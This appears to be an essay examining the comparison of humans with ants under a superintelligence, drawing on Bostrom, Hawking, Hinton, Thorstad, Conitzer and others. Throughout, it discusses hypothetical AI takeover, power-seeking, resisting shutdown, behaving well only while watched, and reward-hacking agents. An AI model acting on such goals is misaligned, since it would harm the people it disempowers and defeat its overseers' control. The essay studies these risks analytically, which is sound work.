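# Would humans be to a superintelligence what ants are to humans?

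## The comparison with ants and the claims inside it

The ant comparison is the claim that a superintelligence, a machine mind far more capable than any human one, would be to humans what humans are to ants. People who warn about such machines use it most, though some who welcome them use a gentler version. Its best-known form comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who took questions from Reddit users in October 2015. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) published the exchange. A teacher of artificial intelligence had asked what to tell students who pictured something like the Terminator. Hawking replied that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", and gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who probably has nothing against ants but will still drown them if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded.

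Hawking used the dam example to correct a picture of evil machines, and it shows that harm doesn't require hatred. The example doesn't mention the engineer's intelligence. The ants lose because somebody has a goal, has the means to reach it and doesn't take them into account. Hawking discussed the size of the intelligence gap in a different answer, about machines that improve themselves, where he said they might end up further above us than we are above snails. He also attached a condition to the dam example, saying that we are in trouble if the machine's goals are not aligned with ours. He urged people to keep humanity out of the ants' position, which suggests he didn't think every superintelligence would necessarily put us there.

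### From Good's machine to Son's goldfish

The idea of a machine far more intelligent than people predates the comparison with ants. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thus thought the outcome for people would depend on the machine's attitude to them, which he treated as separate from its intelligence.

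Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author, used the ant comparison in a 2016 TED talk. According to Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, Harris said that people do not hate ants but "annihilate them without a qualm" when the ants seriously get in the way of a goal, and that machines could one day treat people with similar disregard. He asked the audience to accept three assumptions: that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, that we will go on improving our machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. If all three hold, machines will probably surpass us, and Harris used arithmetic about the speed of electronic circuits to suggest by how much. But none of the three assumptions concerns what the machines would care about, so the argument's only support for their disregard is the comparison with ants.

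Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, used larger animals for his comparison. In a film that the *Guardian* released in November 2023, he said that humans love animals and feel a lot of affection for them, but don't ask their permission before building a highway between two cities. He thought that truly autonomous AIs acting on their own behalf would by default treat people the same way. His claim is in one way more worrying than Hawking's, in which the engineer has no particular feelings about ants, because it implies that a machine that cared about people somewhat might still override them.

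Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, a Japanese investment group and a major backer of OpenAI, has a cheerful version of the comparison. *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (Lee and Hotham, 2025) reports his meeting with President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea on 5 December 2025. Son said that a human brain exceeds a goldfish's by a factor of 10,000 and that AI would exceed the human brain by the same factor, though whether such a number means anything is a question about mental measurement. "We become fish", he said, and the AI becomes like the humans. He found this reassuring because people try to keep their pets happy and live in peace with them, and because a superintelligence does not eat protein and so would have no need to eat us. President Lee laughed and said he was "a bit concerned now".

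Son has since described the relationship differently while keeping the same number. According to The Standard's *Talk of a bubble is blasphemy against AI says SoftBanks Son*, he told SoftBank's 2026 shareholder meeting that artificial superintelligence meant AI 10,000 times smarter than a human. But Son (2026), in *CEO Message*, a statement to investors dated 24 June, called it "a tool, a colleague, and a partner" and denied that it would replace people. The shift could reflect the difference between a chat with a president and a document for shareholders. But Son has used the same figure both when comparing people to goldfish and when calling superintelligence a colleague, which suggests that the supposed size of the gap settles little about how superintelligence would relate to people.

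The comparison returned in September 2026 amid a wave of warnings about extinction. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces the wave to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. A week later the journalist Jonathan Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, wrote that a superintelligence would probably have no more regard for people than people have for ants or spiders. Cook mainly criticizes the billionaires who own the technology, and he makes the comparison in passing, as something "it seems wise to assume". He also says that we cannot begin to fathom the goals such a machine would have, which is hard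 to reconcile with assuming that those goals would leave people out.

A television presenter made the ant comparison at about the same time, during an interview with Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*, an article by the animal-rights group Rise for Animals, recounts the interview. Soares described an AI that takes over critical resources and makes the world uninhabitable for people, without bearing them a grudge. The presenter said that when she finds an ant in her kitchen, she kills it without a second thought and puts down poison to keep others away. She does this without hating the ant, simply because she doesn't want it there.

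The ants at the dam are in the wrong place and die as a side effect, but the ant in the kitchen is the target. The presenter goes to some trouble over it because ants left alone can be a nuisance.

### What counts as a superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of a superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. These domains include science, mathematics, planning, persuasion and business. A chess program doesn't qualify, however strong it is, because it can only play chess. The definition doesn't depend on what the mind wants or whether it is conscious.

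Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. The simplest example is a simulated human brain running on faster hardware. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing person or institution. A quality superintelligence can have thoughts that a human mind could not have, however much time it was given.

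The ant comparison fits some of these forms better than others. Someone who says that we would be ants usually has quality in mind, since no ant would understand hydroelectric power even if it had a million years to think about it. A speed superintelligence would be more like a very quick person. People could not keep up with it, but given time they could follow each step of its reasoning, as a student can spend a month on a proof that took its author an afternoon. Human superiority over ants is also partly collective. No single engineer could build a hydroelectric dam from scratch, because it takes thousands of people and knowledge that many generations wrote down.

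Some critics reject the whole subject. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, calls the idea that AI models will program far better versions of themselves a trope dating from the 1960s, linking to Good's paper, and says nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible. That would be a good reason to doubt that anything will ever occupy the engineer's position, but the comparison is about what would happen to us if something did. Bostrom also treated his own argument as conditional. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* points to his preface, where he says he is not claiming that a breakthrough is near or that anyone can predict its date.

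### The comparison as an argument

A comparison is hard to test as it stands, because people who accept it may be agreeing to quite different things. Critics have dealt with this before by listing premises. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk for web developers, sets out Bostrom's case that way, starting from the bare observation that thinking minds exist. Its subject is how a superintelligence might come about. The ant comparison takes the machine as given and makes claims about how we would then stand to it:

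1. The capability gap, meaning the difference between what the machine can achieve and what people can, will be vast.
2. A gap of that size gives the machine power over people.
3. People will have nothing that the machine needs.
4. The machine will give people's interests no weight.
5. So people will be negligible to the machine.

Only the claim about power seems to be inferred from the vast gap, and even that inference needs evidence. The claims that humans would be useless to a superintelligence and that it wouldn't care about them are separate, and might be false however wide the gap was. People who use the comparison also differ in how firmly they hold the claim about concern. Hawking treated it as a danger to avert. Harris said machines "could" treat us with disregard, Sutskever described what would happen by default, and Cook says "probably". Son accepts the gap and the power but thinks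 a superintelligence would care about us.

The comparison also leaves out a step, because indifference alone hurts nobody. An engineer who never thinks about ants does no harm to an anthill in the next valley. For a superintelligence's indifference to kill people, its projects must also spread to where they live or use up what they live on. Hawking gave a reason to expect this. He cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for the view that an extremely intelligent AI would probably try to survive and acquire resources whatever its final goal, because both help with almost any goal.

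### Four things "negligible" can mean

The conclusion is ambiguous because "negligible" has at least four meanings. People might be unable to affect what the machine does, they might be useless to it, their interests might carry no weight in its decisions, or they might be unable to understand what is going on. Ants at a dam are negligible in all four senses, which makes them a vivid example but a poor guide to how the senses are connected.

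Comparisons with other animals show that these claims don't have to be true together. Son's goldfish is powerless, useless and incapable of understanding its owner, but the owner feeds it. Son even treats uselessness as good news, since nobody farms what they can't use. Livestock, by contrast, are useful to their owners. Rise for Animals suggests that the worst outcome may be "human farming", with machines that breed and hold people for labour and as commodities. Farmed people would be very useful to the machines, whereas the ant comparison assumes people would be useless to them, so the two fears rest on opposite assumptions.

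The presenter's kitchen example has a similar problem. She poisons ants because they could otherwise bother her. Undark's summary of Bostrom's argument says a machine might likewise get rid of people because they tend to switch machines off. That may be a sound reason to worry, but if the machine has to stop people from switching it off, they are not powerless. The more seriously one takes this argument, the less people resemble ants in the path of a reservoir, at least until the machine has won.

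A person can also be at another creature's mercy without being less intelligent than it. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) argues that humans are losing, or have already lost, their place as the most intelligent beings on the planet, and says that we will spend the rest of our lives "sleeping next to a tiger". The image conveys danger, but the tiger is less intelligent than the person beside it, who is vulnerable because they are weaker and have no warning.

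Lack of understanding is probably the least alarming of the four on its own. Most airline passengers cannot explain what keeps the plane up, and most patients cannot check their surgeon's judgement. They can still rely on the pilot and the surgeon because both have reasons to look after them, and because other people who do understand can hold both to account. If no human understands the machine, nobody can hold it to account in this way, and people have to rely much more on its goals.

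### Power without indifference

People confuse two of these claims, domination and indifference, more often than the others, partly because of Hawking's dam example. Domination is having the power to decide another being's fate, whether or not one cares about that being. Indifference is giving that being's interests no weight, without wishing it harm. Undark's retelling of the example describes engineers who "don't care or even notice", then immediately refers to our power to dictate the fate of less intelligent beings.

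Suppose the engineer finds the anthill before the flooding and has someone move it to higher ground. The ants could not have stopped her, bargained with her or understood what she was doing, and she could have left them to drown. She still dominates them completely, but she is not indifferent to them. Indifference can also exist without domination, since a stranger on another continent may give your interests no thought and have no means of affecting you. Evidence that a superintelligence would have power over us is therefore not yet evidence that it would disregard us.

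Undark adds that the engineers don't even notice, which makes the example less apt. Engineers can overlook an anthill, but a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains could hardly overlook eight billion people, their cities and their radio traffic. Its indifference would therefore have to come from what it values rather than from a failure to notice us.

Slight concern for ants might save them when sparing them is easy, but it has the same result as no concern when sparing them is expensive. Moving one anthill takes an hour's work, so an engineer who cared about ants only slightly might do it. The same engineer would not reroute the whole project, which would cost millions. Sutskever's highway is one of the expensive cases, because the drivers and planners like animals, but not enough to accept the expense of sparing them. How people would fare under a machine with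 a little concern for them therefore depends on how much the machine would have to give up to spare them, which is an economic question as much as a moral one.

Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has proposed aiming for this combination of power and concern. Fortune (2026) reports his suggestion that companies give AI "maternal instincts", meaning that they engineer models to want to care for people and protect them. A mother has nearly total power over her infant but cares deeply about it. Nobody has shown how to build such a disposition into a superintelligence. People might also object to being treated as infants, even by a devoted mother, just as President Lee did not seem fully reassured by the prospect of being a pet. That last objection is to domination, and it would stand even if the machine were kind. Hinton's proposal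 also depends on an advantage the ants lacked, which is that people are making the machines and can try to shape what they want.

Different kinds of evidence bear on the four premises. To judge the size of the gap, researchers can calculate how much faster a machine might think, use psychometrics (the science of mental measurement) to assess whether people and machines fit on one scale, and study animal minds to learn what separates a human from an ant and whether anything similar could separate a machine from a human. They can test whether greater ability brings power by setting strong players against weak ones in games and simulations and counting the results. Economics bears on whether people would have anything to offer, especially the theory of comparative advantage, which explains why a party that is better at everything can still gain from trade.

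The claim about concern is the hardest to get evidence on. Philosophers disagree about whether a mind's intelligence constrains its goals at all. Human treatment of ants and other animals is a real case of a far more capable species deciding what happens to less capable ones, but it is only one case, and humans have their own evolved tastes. Experiments on current AI models can directly measure how machines weigh human interests against other things, but it is uncertain how far the results would apply to a superintelligence.

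## Philosophical arguments: does a wider gap bring indifference?

People who use the ant comparison rarely say why a wide gap should lead to disregard. Amnon Eden, who ran a London think tank on intelligent computing, at least stated the link. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a review of the debate for policy makers, he wrote that the wider the intelligence gap, the more indifferent superintelligent beings may be towards humans. He gave three examples: people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, without any wish to enslave them; hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without intending to; and people building a motorway don't hesitate to destroy an anthill.

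The cases support Eden's main point that a machine can be dangerous without malice, but they are little evidence of how the size of the gap matters. To show that indifference grows with the gap, he would have to compare several species and find that we treat those further below us worse. Pigs are much closer to us than ants are, yet a pig in a cramped cage is arguably worse off than most ants. Eden's explanation of the cage also depends on human tastes. If nobody liked bacon, pigs would be just as far below us, but we wouldn't keep them in those cages.

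### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that we can infer almost nothing about what a mind cares about from how intelligent it is. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which would be as useful to a mind that counts grains of sand as to one that cures diseases. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

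The thesis draws support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything about people without starting to care about them. Bostrom argued that the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate, because a strong enough standing desire could override them, or a very intelligent mind might never form them. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. This man will choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom replied that the man could still be superb at planning, which is the ability that makes a machine powerful.

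Writers usually cite the orthogonality thesis as a reason to fear superintelligence, but it is also a problem for Eden's claim. If intelligence and goals can vary independently, we have no reason to expect a more intelligent mind to care less about people. The thesis allows for a superintelligence devoted to human welfare too. Bostrom thought that deliberate effort might produce one, but that a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would probably be easier to build.

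The thesis also concerns only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people slide from the possibility of hostile AI to its likelihood. The objection is fair, since Bostrom's graph doesn't include probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to address likelihood in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page accompanying their book. They argue that most possible minds don't value the flourishing of other kinds of mind, so a sufficiently smart mind wouldn't automatically bring about a good future. This doesn't settle the matter, because engineers don't draw minds at random. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how far engineers' choices narrow the range.

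Other writers doubt that intelligence and values are independent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls stories about machines that turn the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between the two. Classical decision theory also assumes this separation, since it represents what an agent knows and what it wants with separate variables, so it can't be evidence that the separation exists. But even if intelligence and values depend on each other, we still need to know whether more intelligence makes a mind kinder or more indifferent.

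There is some reason to think that a wider gap could make it easier for a superintelligence to take humans into account. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) argues that any finite mind faces a trade-off between moral breadth (how many beings it treats as mattering) and moral depth (how thoroughly it works out how their interests interact). An engineer with a deadline can't think about every anthill in the valley, but a mind with vastly more capacity perhaps could. However, the paper also says that the result depends on how a machine allocates its capacity. A machine with plenty of room to think about people might use all of it for something else, such as calculating digits of pi.

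### Atoms for something else

A machine that didn't care about people might still leave them alone. The main argument that it wouldn't is Omohundro's, which Hawking cited and Bostrom developed into the instrumental convergence thesis that many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate aims. Bostrom's list of these aims includes surviving, acquiring resources, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter and improving technology. Even a modest goal can lead a machine to seek a lot of resources. A machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to check that it had counted correctly, provided that more checking had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do.

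Yudkowsky gave the idea its best-known form in a 2008 essay on AI and global risk. He wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ...". He was describing an AI with molecular nanotechnology, which could rearrange the matter of the solar system and which nobody could oppose. The economist Caplan (2016) published an exchange in which Yudkowsky put the same thought in economic terms, saying that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice.

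The line about atoms is alarming only if the machine's goals give no weight to people and the machine is able to take the atoms. A paperclip maximiser with the abilities of a mouse would care about people just as little as a superintelligent one, but we could easily contain it. So on these premises, the indifference comes from the machine's goal, and the capability gap determines whether anyone can resist.

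A weaker version of Eden's claim still holds, because a wide gap can change how an indifferent machine behaves. Bostrom describes a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. It cooperates with people while that gets it more digits, and stops as soon as it expects to get more by destroying humanity. It never cared about people, but to an observer it would seem to grow more indifferent as the gap widened.

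The gap can also affect an agent's goals. An agent that needs partners may have reason to make itself trustworthy, and Bostrom suggests that it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify the change. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a change made under threat. A stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser and reads its source code. If the maximiser adopts the stronger AI's goal, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. If it refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The maximiser works out that adopting the goal will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites itself to want to preserve ecosystems.

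Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use cases of this kind to separate two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, almost any intelligence and goal can go together in any environment, while in the weak version, almost any such pair can go together in at least one environment. Their cases count against the strong version. They also imply that others, including people, can influence a machine's goals if they have enough leverage. A machine far ahead of everyone else would not be subject to that pressure, so a wide gap could preserve any indifference it already had.

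The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that instrumental convergence supports much less than people suppose. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Everyone is threatened only if the third is true. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. A slight flaw in a machine's goals wouldn't be enough for catastrophe either. A machine that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, the machine would have to place far too little weight on the harm of disempowering people, or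 value something else so much that it outweighed that harm.

Thorstad's distinction seems right, and his bank example shows how the argument depends on indifference. He leaves the bank alone because he already cares about other people. Without that concern, or fear of the police, he would have fairly good reason to rob it. Instrumental convergence describes what a powerful machine would probably do if it were already indifferent to people, so it can't explain why the machine would be indifferent.

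Thorstad also suggests that greater ability makes bad goals less likely, because systems that are more capable and meet more kinds of situation have less scope to learn the wrong lesson from training. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence that capable systems understand what people want, but weak evidence that they care. An indifferent machine that understood people well would give the same answer, and Thorstad notes that a system that aimed to disempower humanity would be unlikely to reveal it. Experiments that measure how current models weigh human interests are a more direct test.

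### Could a better reasoner discover that people matter?

Some philosophers expect the opposite of what Eden predicted. If there are moral truths, as there are mathematical truths, then a better reasoner should be better at finding them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism (the view that good and bad are objective) is correct, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to agree on values. A machine that was a genuine moral agent would then follow the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. On this view, a superintelligence might treat us better than we treat ants because it was further above us. But the paper also points out that people can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, so a machine that knew the moral truth might still ignore it.

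Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon don't try to show that a superintelligence would be good. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue instead that the usual case for fearing it uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They set the case out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would then be unable to control it.
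2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The first premise, they say, is about general intelligence, the broad kind humans have, but greater in every respect. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal without questioning the goal. Each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but because the senses differ, the two don't combine into a valid argument.

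Müller and Cannon's best illustration is a program that plays the board game Go. Existing programs play far better than any human and threaten nobody, because they consider nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, a much improved version would have to think more widely and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it might win more often if it killed all humans. But if it can think of that, Müller and Cannon ask, why can't it also think that "some things are more important than me winning at Go"? People can reflect on their goals and give them up, even if they had been raised to care only about counting sand. It looks arbitrary to deny that a superintelligence could do the same.

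Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but asks what standard it would use to judge them. If a paperclip maximiser considers whether to care about ecosystems instead, its goal at that moment is still to make paperclips. It will therefore compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and will nearly always keep the one it has. Häggström also denies that there is an arbitrary limit on which thoughts the Go program can have. The program can consider the idea that killing people is bad without accepting it, much as it can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the idea is false.

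This reply works well for a machine with one clear goal. When people revise their goals, they usually weigh one thing they care about against another, and a pure paperclip maximiser has nothing to weigh its goal against. But nobody has shown that training would produce such a machine. One with many partly conflicting goals might have as much to reflect on as we do. Häggström also concedes that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what his opponents dispute.

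He then says that moral truth could protect us only if an objective morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and learning it compels the agent to act on it. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it. Bostrom thinks that orthogonality could hold even if moral facts did motivate everyone who fully understood them, since a mind might be brilliant at planning but lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. Müller and Cannon would presumably answer that a mind so blind to ethics isn't generally intelligent. Even if they are right, such a mind could still harm us as a side effect of its plans.

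The moral truth would also have to be good for people, and it might not be. Suppose the right thing to do is whatever produces the most pleasure and the least suffering. A superintelligence that followed this rule might convert all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are a poor arrangement by that measure, so we would die. As Häggström recounts, Bostrom once suggested a compromise that would reserve the Milky Way for people and devote a hundred billion other galaxies to pleasure. Müller and Cannon accept that a superintelligence might judge human extinction ethically best, though they add that this need not involve harming anyone. Unlike the engineer at the dam, a machine that reached such a verdict could have given every person's interests full weight.

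Häggström concludes that the chance of a moral rescue lowers the risk without removing it. That seems reasonable, though how much it lowers the risk depends on how likely one thinks it is that three contested philosophical claims are all true.

### Parents and infants

Newborn babies contradict Eden's claim. A newborn can't plan, talk or feed itself, and an adult pig outdoes it at almost everything. Yet most parents care about their baby more than about anyone else, despite the enormous gap between them. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*, reports that Hinton used this example at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025. He called a mother and her baby the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. "Control" is too strong a word, since the baby relies on its mother wanting it to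 do well and doesn't outwit or overpower her.

In an interview published in December 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), Hinton explained that evolution put enormous effort into making mothers want to care for their babies. A mother can't stand the sound of her baby crying, hormones reward her for looking after it, and she genuinely cares about it. This doesn't depend on intelligence, since mice nurse their pups and ants tend their larvae. Natural selection favoured parental care because offspring carry their parents' genes and die without help, and no such history connects a machine to us. Devotion is therefore possible across a vast gap in intelligence, but the example of mothers gives no reason to expect it from a machine unless somebody builds it in.

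Hinton's proposal requires the machine to want the baby to be well, and instilling that desire is harder than copying the signals. A machine that learned only to dislike crying could soundproof the nursery instead of helping the baby. In a similar, small-scale case that Thorstad recounts, researchers rewarded an artificial agent for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

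If somebody did manage to give a machine maternal instincts, its care might last. Hinton told Zhao that such a machine wouldn't remove those instincts even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers wouldn't switch theirs off to make life easier, because they know the child would suffer. Häggström's paperclip maximiser keeps its goal for the same reason. A capable mind tends to protect the goals it already has, so a great deal depends on which goals it starts with. Hinton still expects some failures, and he thinks only other AI mothers could restrain a rogue one.

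*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes an attempt to build care of this kind into neural networks. The network learns to care first, and after that its reward can no longer change that. The care acts as a boundary that is never worth crossing, however valuable the network's other goals become. This is stricter than giving people some fixed weight in the machine's decisions, because a large enough gain could outweigh it. The paper also reverses Hinton's picture by arguing that "before a machine can be a mother, it has to be a child", which means that somebody has to bring it up.

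### Ants did not make us

Unlike ants, people can influence how the more intelligent being develops. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes this point about chimpanzees. Some argue that humans now control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. He finds this suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, for instance, but have never controlled the fate of mice. More importantly, he says, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control many aspects of how they build AI. They choose what a system learns from and which behaviour to reward, and they can decide not to build it.

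People get the first attempt at setting a superintelligence's goals, which is probably the biggest difference between its relation to us and ours to ants. This bears directly on indifference, because if goals and intelligence are independent, somebody or something has to settle the goals. Carlsmith cautions that having some control doesn't mean having enough, and he finds the comparison between evolution and machine learning sobering. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet many of us use contraception. Training can go astray in a similar way. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks such mistakes are typical of very simple systems, and they are a long way from catastrophe.

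People can also rival a superintelligence, at least for a while. They can switch it off or restrict its resources, and whoever built it could build another with different goals. That makes people much harder to ignore than ants, which have never threatened to create a rival to humans.

A wider gap may not make humans safer. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that humans might be potential threats and are certainly physical resources. Humans who were only resources might be spared if they lived somewhere inconvenient, like ants in the next valley. Distance would protect them much less if they were threats, because people anywhere on Earth who could build a rival would give the machine a reason to come after them. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, in which contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A machine seeking power would actively work against the people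 trying to stop it.

Being a threat is better than going unnoticed only if people can still carry out the threat. As long as they can stop the machine, it has reason to bargain with them, or at least to behave well while they are watching. Once it can defeat them at little risk, their remaining ability to cause trouble becomes a reason to act against them. The worst position is to be dangerous enough to be worth removing and too weak to prevent it. Even then the machine might only disarm people, if that was easier than killing them. They would then be back in the ants' position, and their survival would depend on the machine's goals and on what it would have to give up to spare them.

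### If ants could give us orders

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asks whether it would be enough for a superintelligence to sincerely do what people want if the gap between them really were as wide as the one between humans and ants. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and he writes seven short memoirs by the servants. The humans must do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, which may differ from what humans think is good for ants. He assumes that each method of control works as designed, and asks only how the ants would fare.

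In the second memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on farms that cover much of the land, release them beside the ant colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a large number of ants first, which truly saddens the humans, but the system maximises their satisfaction on average. If the ants understood this, they would prefer to have no humans. The story resembles the paperclip one, but Conitzer stresses that anyone can see in advance what is wrong with telling a superintelligence to make paperclips, whereas the ants could never have foreseen an anteater farm, and nobody could explain one to them afterwards.

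The obvious remedy, allowing only actions that the ants can recognise, would rule out the anteater farms but also medicine. In the fifth memoir, a fungus attacks the colonies. The humans have studied disease and know what it is. They may lead an infected ant away, since ants understand that, but they may not develop an antifungal, because no ant could make sense of one, and many colonies collapse.

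In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except change the ants' way of life. They cover Mars with laboratories, spread through the galaxy and start work on meteorites and volcanoes to protect one species on one planet. The ants are safe and know nothing about it. Conitzer allows that some people would accept this for themselves, and it seems the best of these outcomes. Yet the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills, and the rule forbids anyone to offer them the chance.

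The seventh memoir is an attempt to fix that. In it, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop faster. The Council's members disagree about this, and no ant can settle the argument. There may be no answer, because an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following the humans' idea of what is good for ants, and the ants would lose the control that the exercise was meant to give them.

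None of these humans disregards the ants as Hawking's engineer does. Even the anteater farmers mourn the ants they lose. The gap still harms the ants, because they can't give sensible instructions about options they can't conceive of. Conitzer concludes that people would face the same difficulty with a true superintelligence, which would probably have options that no human could have imagined and that our concepts would fit awkwardly at best. He thinks the alignment approaches that engineers can test today are relatively less likely to work on such a mind. He values them for weaker systems and suspects that many researchers have weaker systems in mind, perhaps without realising it.

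A baby can't give its mother instructions, but it gets by because she already knows roughly what a human child needs. Conitzer considers whether something could guide a superintelligence in the same way. If moral realism is true, he says, we might feel more comfortable leaving matters to a superintelligence, since there would be a right answer and it would be more likely than we are to find it. But he wonders whether we would accept that answer, which might be to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with a society of a particular kind of lizard.

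## Economic arguments: would people be useless to a superintelligence?

When somebody suggests that a superintelligence might trade with people instead of killing them, a common reply is that we don't trade with ants, because they have nothing we want and if they did we could just take it. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, thinks this reply is wrong about ants.

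Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for. They could clean the inside of a pipe or the outside of a skyscraper, carry glue to a crack, check a wall cavity for smoke, or leave the kitchen when asked. We couldn't get these services by force, because killing ants would gain us only some dirt and a few crumbs.

Grace estimated a daily wage for ants. An ant eats about 2 mg of food a day, so a million ants need 2 kg, which costs around $3 if they are fed sugar. She raised this to $5 to make the job more attractive than foraging. To estimate how much work they would do, she used the example of a meat ant colony that strips a 1.5 kg bandicoot carcass in three weeks. That colony moves about 70 g a day, probably more than the crumbs that fall on the floor of a small cafeteria. It could therefore clean that floor for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an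 hour.

These guesses are not quite consistent, since a colony that ate 2 kg a day would finish the bandicoot in less than a day. Ants may eat much less than 2 mg a day, or a meat ant colony may have far fewer than a million members, and either correction would make the ants better value.

Grace concludes that the real obstacle to trading with ants is communication. People can't explain a job to ants or show that they would pay for it, and ants may lack the memory to keep a promise for even five minutes. AI systems can talk to us, so this obstacle wouldn't exist between them and people. She considers the objection that a superintelligence's concepts would be beyond us, and answers that a useful deal needs very few of them. Even being able to tell ants "go over there and we won't kill you" would be a big improvement. Whether she is right that so few concepts would be enough depends on how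 minds differ.

Bees are a problem for her argument, because people use them on a large scale without bargaining. Beekeepers drive hives wherever they want them, calm the bees with smoke, artificially inseminate queens, and replace the honey they take with cheap syrup. Dogs are a harder case, because they can understand commands and rewards, yet a dog that earns its trainer millions is still rewarded with biscuits. This suggests that being able to communicate isn't enough to get a weaker party decent terms if the stronger party can own it.

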